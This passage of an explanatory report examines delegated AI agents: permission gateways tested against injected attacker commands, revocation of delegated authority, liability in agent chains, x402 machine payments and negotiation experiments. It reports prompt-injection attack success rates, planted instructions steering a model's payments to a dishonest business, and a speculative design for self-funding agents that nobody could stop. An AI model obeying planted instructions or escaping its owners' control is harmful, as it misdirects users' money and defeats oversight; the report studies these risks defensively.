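The alternative is a shared record of everything spent under Ruth's grant. The wallet can keep one because both helpers' tokens contain the same identifier. It has to check and update the record in a single step. Otherwise, if both helpers tried to pay at the same moment, it might compare each payment with the full €1,500 before recording either. A safe wallet reserves €850 for the flights, then refuses the €800 hotel because only €650 is left. If the flight payment fails, it releases the €850. A shared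 record does not help if one helper pays through another wallet that doesn't check it.

### Recording a chain and narrowing it

A token can name every agent in a chain without limiting any of them. Token exchange, for example, can record that the hotel agent acts for the assistant, which acts for Ruth. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that token exchange doesn't work out a smaller permission at each step. The hotel agent could appear correctly in the record and still be able to spend the whole €1,500. The record would help Ruth find out who spent her money, but it wouldn't prevent the spending. She needs a record as well as a limit, because the macaroon above limits the hotel agent to €600 but its codes don't show who added that condition.

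Muruaga proposes a system in which a gateway outside the language model checks every action before it reaches a tool and records each one it allows. At each handover, the new agent receives only the resources, types of action and kinds of data that its parent had and its own role allows. It is also barred from every combination of actions forbidden to its parent, and the gateway may forbid more.

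The gateway tracks several budgets too, including the number of handovers, the number of irreversible actions and the amount of computing used. Whatever an agent has already used also counts against any new agent it creates. One budget limits possible damage. Each resource has a score between 0 and 1, and an agent can use only resources whose scores fit within its remaining budget. By default, this budget's ceiling falls by 30% at each handover. If Ruth's employer starts at 1, its first agent gets 0.7, that agent's helper 0.49 and the helper's own helper about 0.34. In Muruaga's example scores, a shared team document is 0.40, so the first helper could open it but the second could not. A customer's personal record is 0.72, too high even for the first agent. This protects the record, but it would also block an agent with a good reason to read it.

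Muruaga proves two theorems about the system. The first is that an agent can never reach more than the agent above it could, provided that scope narrows at each handover, budgets carry over, and damage scores are the same throughout the chain. The second is that no series of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome, provided that the list of forbidden combinations is complete and doesn't change during the session, and that the gateway checks requests one at a time.

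Neither theorem directly solves the €1,800 problem. The first compares each agent with its parent, not with other helpers, so the gateway also has to count both helpers' transfers against the same budget. The system could block a third bank transfer if the budget allowed two, but it isn't designed to check the amount of each transfer.

The tests covered 3,154 cases, most of them from existing collections of simulated attacks. In the AgentDojo tests below, Muruaga inserted the attacker's command directly into the agent's work to see whether the gateway would stop an agent that had already been taken over.

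| Type of attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing data (InjecAgent, 544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm through a single action (InjecAgent, 510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Sending data or money out (AgentDojo) | 75% to 100% | 0% |
| Destroying data (AgentDojo) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records or bookings (AgentDojo) | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The first result depended heavily on the list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the data-stealing attacks succeeded. The system also reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve blocked actions and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

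Most of the evidence concerns forbidden combinations rather than delegation. Only 99 of the 3,154 test cases involved chains of agents, with two to eight handovers. The system gave the expected answer in all 99, allowing 23 and refusing 76. This is good evidence that the software follows its own rules, but the tests used no data from real deployments.

### Withdrawing one link in a web of agents

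An agent can receive authority from more than one other agent. Suppose Ruth's travel assistant and her calendar assistant both let a maps agent see her itinerary, and the maps agent shares it with a traffic agent run by another company. Ruth then withdraws the travel assistant's permission to use the maps agent. Shutting off every agent that received access through the travel assistant would disable the maps and traffic agents, even though the calendar assistant still has her permission to use them.

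*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes a more precise rule. An agent loses its authority only if every path from the user to that agent went through the withdrawn link. Software lists the agents Ruth's authority can reach with the link, then those it can reach without the link. Agents that are only on the first list lose their authority. Here both lists are the same, so no agent loses its authority.

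If Ruth had never involved the calendar assistant, the maps and traffic agents should both lose access. A company that can revoke access only within its own systems might stop the maps agent but not the traffic agent. VERA addresses this by using signed records of each delegation, which let another company check the result for itself.

When several links are withdrawn at once, the effects have to be calculated together. If Ruth withdraws both assistants' links to the maps agent, the maps and traffic agents both lose access. Checking each withdrawal separately misses this, because each check assumes the other link remains. In tests on randomly generated webs, combining the results of separate checks missed at least one agent that lost access about 21% of the time.

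Liu and colleagues also ran 25 workflow set-ups 20 times each in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. In 320 cases, they withdrew a link to an agent that still had authority by another route. VERA preserved that agent's authority every time, whereas a method that shut off everything below the link always removed it. A method that revoked authority only within a single organisation missed agents in all 880 cases where the revocation should have reached another organisation. The researchers designed the workflows, so these figures don't show how often either mistake happens in practice.

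The rule assumes that one valid path is enough. If Ruth wanted both assistants to agree before the maps agent could act, losing either link should stop it. She would also need a different method if someone had hacked the maps agent, because she would want to cut it off completely.

VERA determines who should lose authority, but it doesn't communicate that decision. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed the plan, so delegated agents' grants still need short expiry times.

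### Small misunderstandings in a long chain

A helper can stay within every limit and still misunderstand what Ruth wanted. Tomašev and colleagues therefore argue that delegation should transfer authority, responsibility and accountability together. The hotel agent needs authority to book a room, but it must also be clear which parts of the job it is responsible for, such as checking the dates, and who answers for the result. If the assistant passes on only the authority, each agent may assume that another has checked the dates.

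In management research, the "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions that someone follows without question. For today's models this range is wide, because they generally comply unless a request breaks a safety rule. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant for somewhere quiet to stay. The assistant asks a travel agent program for a hotel in a quiet area, the travel agent program asks a hotel agent for one outside the centre, and the hotel agent asks a booking agent for any room at least ten kilometres out. The booking agent picks a hotel beside a motorway. Each request was close to the one before and none was unsafe, so no agent objected.

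If each of these four handovers has a 95% chance of preserving what Ruth meant, the chance that all four do is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

So she would get what she asked for about 81% of the time. The 95% is only an illustration, and multiplying assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one handover doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. But agents that run on the same model may misread the same requests. The figure would be 95% if their errors always occurred together and 80% if they never did. A later agent might also notice an earlier mistake and correct it.

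*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) describes the same problem in terms of value. The gap between the last agent's goal and the user's welfare equals the sum of the gaps added at each handover. If the assistant overvalues a hotel by €20 and the hotel agent adds a further €30, the final estimate is €50 too high. If the hotel agent instead lowers the estimate by €30, the final estimate is €10 too low. This follows from how Perrier defines the gaps, so it is not a finding about real agents.

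Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a request is safe but ambiguous, and to challenge it or ask a person. The booking agent, for example, could ask whether Ruth wants quiet or just to be away from the centre. Asking at every handover would bring back approval fatigue, so they suggest asking only in uncertain or important cases.

They also propose "liability firebreaks", set points in a chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the user for fresh authority. A firebreak before a non-refundable booking would give Ruth a chance to correct the search area.

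*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a framework that draws on research into human organisations and existing technical designs. It doesn't test whether agents can recognise ambiguity or whether firebreaks reduce mistakes.

### Who is responsible at the end of the chain

Suppose the hotel agent books a non-refundable €580 room in the wrong week. Under Section 2351 of the California Civil Code, a lawfully appointed human sub-agent represents the principal just as the first agent does, and the first agent isn't responsible to outsiders for what the sub-agent does. By analogy, the hotel could hold Ruth to the booking and would have no claim against her assistant's provider. If the first agent had no authority to appoint a sub-agent, California law treats the sub-agent as working for the first agent, not the principal.

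Tomašev and colleagues think liability should follow the contracts one link at a time. To recover the money, Ruth would claim from her assistant's provider. The provider couldn't excuse itself by blaming the hotel agent, but it could claim from the company that runs that agent. Ruth wouldn't have to pursue a company she may never have heard of, and the provider would have a reason to choose other agents carefully and check their work. But if the hotel agent's terms limit its liability to €50, the provider has to bear the other €530. If the provider's own terms exclude such losses, Ruth bears the full €580.

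A firebreak would settle the matter in advance, because the provider would have agreed to cover everything further down the chain, probably for a fee. A provider that couldn't afford to promise that could have its agent stop and ask Ruth instead, and she would take on more of the risk each time she approved.

Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding a person to a chain merely to take the blame. They call this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If four agents have already chosen the area, the hotel and the dates, and Ruth sees only a price and an approval button, her approval is a weak reason to hold her responsible for their mistakes.

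## How trade between machines differs from acting for a person

Every agent in Ruth's Lisbon chain was acting for her, even if it misunderstood what she wanted. In trade between machines, each agent acts for a different owner, and the agents find, hire and pay one another without any person deciding on individual transactions. The buying agent gives the selling agent money but none of its owner's authority, so attenuation doesn't apply.

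### From Contract Net to paid requests

The idea of programs contracting work to other programs goes back to 1980, when the computer scientist Reid Smith published the Contract Net Protocol. One program, the manager, announces a task, and other programs bid or decline. The manager awards the task to the bidder that suits it best, and the winner later reports either the result or that it can't finish. Smith's example was a network of sensors, in which all the programs served the same purpose and none could gain by overstating what it could do.

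Programs with different owners can gain by abandoning tasks they have agreed to do. A contractor working for its owner's profit might bid for every task and complete only the best-paid ones, because failure in Smith's design led to a message but no penalty. In 1995 Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed an extension that set a price in advance for backing out.

A present-day exchange has fewer bids and adds a payment. Suppose a travel company's agent updates its hotel listings and needs night-time noise data for a street in Lisbon. A mapping firm's agent sells such data.

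1. The listings agent finds the mapping agent through its Agent Card, a file that describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. The card is part of Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation.
2. The listings agent requests the noise level for the street.
3. The mapping firm's server replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which had long been dormant. The reply gives the price, say 2 cents, and the address to pay.
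4. The listings agent signs an authorisation to transfer 2 cents and repeats the request with the signature attached. It pays in USDC, a digital coin that its issuer, Circle, keeps equal to one dollar.
5. A company known as a facilitator checks the signature, submits the transfer to a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and pays the network's fee.
6. The mapping agent returns the figure.

Steps 3 to 5 follow x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes it as the most widely adopted of four new standards for payments by agents. Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google are among the 40 members of the foundation that took over x402 in July.

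### How much of the traffic is genuine

The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments by the third quarter of 2026 on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that more than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents, an amount so small that a card company's fee can exceed it. Developers typically put money in an agent's wallet, and the agent spends it on things like live web data, security checks for software, or help from a more capable AI model.

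The number of payments is a poor measure of the amount of trade. Facilitators cover the network fees, so a payment costs the payer almost nothing beyond the money transferred. The blockchain also doesn't show who controls a wallet, so an operator can send money back and forth between its own wallets millions of times. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million payments made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. These totaled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. To sort the payments, they traced where the wallets' money came from and where it ended up.

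| What the records show | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: the payer and recipient were in the same linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the money went outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets, for example, made 27 million payments to themselves in a campaign in November 2025. In another case, somebody put $40 or $50 into each of 337 wallets, which then made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient. That recipient sent 98% of the money back to the funder.

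Internal payments may be genuine, because a company that manages wallets for many customers could produce the same pattern while doing real business. Ling and colleagues therefore put genuine trade between $187,861, the amount that reached a service listed in Coinbase's public catalogue, and $20.3 million, the amount that could not be proven fake.

Hodge examined $52.7 million in x402 payments made on three blockchains since May 2025 to estimate how much came from AI agents. Removing self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. An ordinary script leaves the same record as an agent, so Hodge judged by behaviour, treating varied payment amounts as a sign of an agent. This method would count an agent that repeatedly bought one service at a fixed price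 as a script, so the true share may be higher.

Some published totals are much larger. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted every payment of the same technical form on five blockchains in August. Almost all of the money went through one bridge, a service that moves funds between blockchains, and agents' payments totalled about the price of a used car.

Chainalysis also found that about 90% of the active wallets it followed received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. Grigera Naón thinks this shows that developers are funding continuing work. But operators topping up wallets that pay their own hubs could also explain the deposits, so they are weak evidence of a growing market.

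The payments also do not look like agents hiring one another. Ling and colleagues compared the 40 busiest recipients and found that a typical pair had no payers in common. Money flowed to these recipients and rarely back. The researchers acknowledge that a legitimate data service with many customers would have a similar pattern. Such a service would still be closer to a vending machine than to Smith's auction. Supply was also thin. The catalogue's 25,163 offers on Base led to only 811 recipients, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

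### Ruth's purchase and the machine's

The table compares an agent that buys concert tickets for Ruth with the agent that buys noise data.

| | An agent acting for Ruth | Agents trading for different owners |
|---|---|---|
| Where authority comes from | Ruth's grant for a particular errand | The company or developer that funds the wallet, usually for a whole class of purchases |
| Who sets the limits | Ruth, within what her provider, wallet and services allow | The developer, through the wallet or the software around the agent |
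| What the system checks | At best, whether the order meets conditions Ruth has signed | Whether a valid payment has arrived |
| Speed and number | A few purchases, often slow enough for her to approve | Potentially thousands an hour, mostly for cents |
| Remedy | Cancellation rights, card disputes, or a claim against the seller or provider | Often only to stop buying, unless a third party holds the money |
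| Who is bound | Usually Ruth | Usually the agents' owners, if anyone can identify them |

In both cases a person or company has authorised the spending. Ruth authorises an errand she has in mind, whereas the travel company authorises a budget, and nobody there may learn that its agent bought a noise reading. The company has a purpose for the listings but no particular wish about this purchase, so the agent has less to misunderstand.

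The payment protocol does not keep the agent within that purpose. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) notes that x402 neither sets an agent's spending authority nor confirms that a seller has delivered. A mandate under AP2 would at least let the seller compare an order with conditions the user had signed. In the noise purchase, the mapping firm checks that it will receive 2 cents, and the sale goes through even if the listings agent has asked about the wrong street or the figure is made up.

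Limits therefore have to come from other software. In August, Amazon Web Services released a payment feature for agents that lets developers set a budget and an expiry time for each session. The feature checks every proposed payment against the budget before signing it. A session budget matters even when each payment is tiny. If a fault made the listings agent buy the same 2-cent figure ten times a second, it would spend $720 in an hour. A limit of 10 cents per payment would never stop it, but a session budget of $20 would stop it in under two minutes.

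A bank's usual safeguards might miss the fault too. Hodge notes that agents' payments are too small to reach almost any value threshold, but so frequent that they exceed almost every threshold for number. A person also has no chance to hold or review a payment, because the agent signs the transfer and the facilitator submits it straight away.

If the data is wrong, the travel company has little practical recourse. Suing over 2 cents isn't worthwhile, and a blockchain transfer has no card network behind it to reverse the charge. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a direct x402 payment, which gives the seller the money at once, and an escrow version, in which a shared contract on the blockchain holds the buyer's payment and releases it to the seller later. Escrow protects the buyer better by allowing time to object, but somebody or something still has to decide whether the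 data was good enough, and that decision could easily cost more than the data itself.

The rules on contracts made by software also apply here, so the travel company and the mapping firm would normally be the parties to the sale. But a wallet address doesn't identify a company. Registries let people declare that they own an agent's address, and Hodge reports that these declarations are voluntary, unverified and uncommon.

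One errand can involve both trade between machines and acting for a person. While looking for a quiet hotel, Ruth's assistant might buy the noise figure from a mapping firm's agent. That agent works for the firm, so it would owe Ruth nothing beyond the data. The purchase would count against her budget, and she might reasonably object if her assistant spent €30 on data to save her €20 on a room.

### An agent with its own wallet

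Some developers and researchers want to remove the owner's continuing role. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that agents without financial autonomy still depend on human sponsors. An agent that earned money could pay for its own computing power and hire specialised agents without human involvement.

Suppose a developer puts $200 in a wallet for an agent that translates shop listings at 5 cents each. For each listing, the agent pays 1 cent to use a language model and 1 cent to a proofreading agent, which leaves 3 cents. It also rents a server for $6 a day, so it needs 200 jobs a day to break even. At 150 jobs a day, it would lose $1.50 a day, and the $200 would last about four and a half months.

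*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) states the same condition more generally, that expected revenue has to cover operating costs. Few sellers on x402 come close to meeting it. Ling and colleagues found that the catalogue's recipients on Base that had received any payment had a median lifetime revenue of $3.96, which is less than the cost of running Omar's server for one day.

If the agent broke even, Omar would not have to approve any of its purchases. But he still gave it very broad authority, once, when he chose the work, launched the agent and supplied its first money.

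**Whose money is it?** A program can't own property, so the $200 is still Omar's, and the earnings probably are too. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper, describes agents that create their own keys inside secure hardware, so that even the person who launched one can't extract its keys or sign in its place. Omar would then be unable to spend the money, but that wouldn't make it the agent's. *Self-Sovereign Agent* also describes a kind of taxation, in which the agent moves part of its surplus to a wallet it shares with its developer. If Omar collected profits this way, he would find it harder to argue that the business wasn't his.

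The person running an ordinary agent can stop it by emptying its wallet or turning off its server, and the company that supplies the language model can close the account. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) therefore distinguishes automation from autonomy. A wallet lets an agent trade without human approval, but the agent still depends on the people who run its model and computers.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* maintains that nobody could stop an agent with sealed keys that buys its computing from a decentralised network. The agent would go dormant when it ran out of money, and anyone could revive it by sending more. The claim that nobody could stop it seems somewhat overstated for today's agents. The model has to run on somebody's machines, and each host can refuse to run it, although the agent may find another. Circle can also freeze USDC held at a particular address, and Hodge found that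 99.6% of x402 value moved in USDC. An agent could switch to a coin without such controls, but would then have trouble finding suppliers that accept it.

If the agent mistranslates an allergy warning and a shopper falls ill, the shopper or the shop could try to sue Omar for launching it carelessly, provided they can find him. If he is anonymous, they are left with a model company, a hardware maker and a network of computer owners. Each contributed something, but none could see what the agent was doing.

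### Registered owners, legal persons or borrowed funds

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a chapter for economists, argues that markets depend on legal identity more than people tend to notice. In the United States, a company has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts, and this makes others willing to sign contracts with it. AI agents have no such system, and the chapter considers two ways to build one.

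A law could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that is responsible for everything it does. The shopper would then know to sue Omar. But the law rarely holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and owners are giving agents increasingly general instructions. If Omar told his agent only to "make money with languages", he could say that he never expected it to translate allergy warnings. Strict liability would rule out that excuse, but it might also deter careful developers from launching useful agents.

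Alternatively, the law could treat an agent as a legal person, as it treats a company, so that people could sue the agent itself. The agent would need assets that a court could seize. If the court awarded the shopper $5,000 but the agent's wallet held only $80, the shopper would get $80. An owner could keep the wallet nearly empty by regularly withdrawing the surplus. Lawmakers would therefore have to require a minimum reserve or insurance, and courts would need another way to take the money if the wallet's keys were sealed.

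Hadfield and Koh also ask what records should be kept of an agent's conduct. An agent has more reason to keep its contracts if buyers can see whether it broke earlier ones. But permanent records might exclude an agent because of one accident, and poorly secured ones would let it erase its past or buy another agent's good reputation. They suggest that agents may need the equivalent of a professional licence for some work, such as law or finance. They offer these ideas mainly as questions for research.

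PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) takes the opposing view that agents may not need money, only permission to spend it. A company's treasury would keep the funds in one place, and its agents would receive spending authority limited by amount, purpose and recipient. Virtual cards, digital coins and bank transfers would just be different ways to carry out an approved payment.

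If Omar's company used this arrangement, the three questions would be easy to answer. The money would belong to the company, the company could withdraw the permission, and customers would know whom to sue. The agent could still do the translations. The advantage of a separate wallet is that an agent with $200 can't lose more than that, whereas a badly written permission might expose the whole account. But a company can get the same protection by moving a small sum into a wallet it still controls. The case for giving the agent sole control of the money is therefore much weaker than the case for letting it pay without asking each time.

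### What happens in a market of agents

Researchers have mostly had to study such markets in simulations. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built one at Microsoft in which some agents represented customers and others restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A customer might want a certain dish at a place with live music and outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched, exchanged messages with businesses, received offers and paid. If the order met every requirement, the customer gained its value minus its price. Otherwise, the customer lost whatever the agent had paid.

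When the agents had to write their own searches, the leading commercial models still did better than a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right items and ignored other features. When the agents received the three best matches instead, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents could find out whether a restaurant had live music by asking, which they couldn't have learned from a price list.

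When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. An agent that can ask thirty plumbers may therefore not choose a better one.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third, which gave the fastest business an advantage of 10 to 30 times in most tests. A restaurant in such a market would gain more by responding faster than by improving its food. Some of this should be easy to fix, for example with software that blocks payment until several offers have arrived.

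False claims and planted instructions had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but planted instructions often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the dishonest business. The tests used 2025 models in a market where agents did not learn from experience. Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to agents' mistakes, since each agent was told to serve its own customer and had no competing aim.

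#### When one side has the better agent

Ruth might use a cheap agent to bargain with a large shop's expensive one. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over real cars, electronics and homes. The buyer's agent had a budget, the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the two could exchange offers for up to 30 rounds. To measure the effect of unequal agents, the researchers compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal whichever models took part.

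| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Change from two strong agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Strong | Buyer pays 1.1% to 2.1% more |
| Strong | Weak | Seller receives 6.9% to 14.1% less |

The strong model was DeepSeek-R1, and the weak ones were GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models. A 2% difference on a $30,000 car is $600. Sellers had more to lose in this experiment, but a large shop can afford a good agent more easily than most of its customers can.

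Weak agents also broke their instructions more often. The smallest Qwen model went over its buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. Even agents that stayed within the budget bargained less when it was generous. Some revealed the budget early, and the seller's agent then asked for and got more than the list price.

Better models largely avoid the worst bargaining errors. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, found that the weakest group of models accepted loss-making contracts in 22.4% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest group in none. But model families from different developers still differed in whether they tended to favour the buyer or the seller, and these leanings remained when the researchers changed how they described the cost of delay. An agent that avoids loss-making deals may therefore still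 regularly accept worse terms than it could have obtained.

The best evidence involving real goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received $100 to spend. Their agents traded on Slack without consulting them. The market ran four times with the same people and goods. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each person had an even chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants actually exchanged the goods from one all-Opus run, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

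When selling the same item, Opus earned its users $2.68 more than Haiku did, and when buying, it paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The participants barely noticed the difference, giving Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 11 preferred the results of their Haiku run.

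The instructions people gave their agents made much less difference than which model the agent used. People who asked for hard bargaining did not pay significantly less, and they did not sell for significantly more once Anthropic allowed for their higher asking prices. The participants were volunteers from one company, which also sells both models, and the market wasn't very competitive. Even a capable agent could misjudge what its user wanted, as when one bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

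Hard bargaining may matter more as agents get better at it. Hadfield and Koh draw on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people can gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than they are. Owners can adjust an AI agent's eagerness much more freely than a person's. Suppose a bicycle is worth $80 to Ruth and $50 to its seller, so any price in between benefits both. If Ruth sets her agent to pay no more than $60 and the seller sets theirs to accept no less than $70, there is no sale, and they lose the $30 they could have shared.

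In some experiments agents exploit the other side, but they can also benefit it. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games with different kinds of AI help. They preferred an adviser that suggested offers, but groups gained most in total when an agent negotiated alone. Players without AI help also benefited, because the autonomous agents proposed trades that were good for both sides. People often ignored or weakened the adviser's suggestions, so keeping the final say can reduce what they gain, even when they prefer to have it.

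*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reviews several proposals to protect people whose agents are weaker. One is to guarantee everyone a reasonably good basic agent. Another is to give agents credentials that show their ability, so that each deals only with others of similar strength. Credentials would suit trades between individuals, like those in Project Deal, better than shopping. If every large shop uses a strong agent, Ruth can't avoid facing one unless the shop agrees to use a weaker agent or offer her a fixed price.
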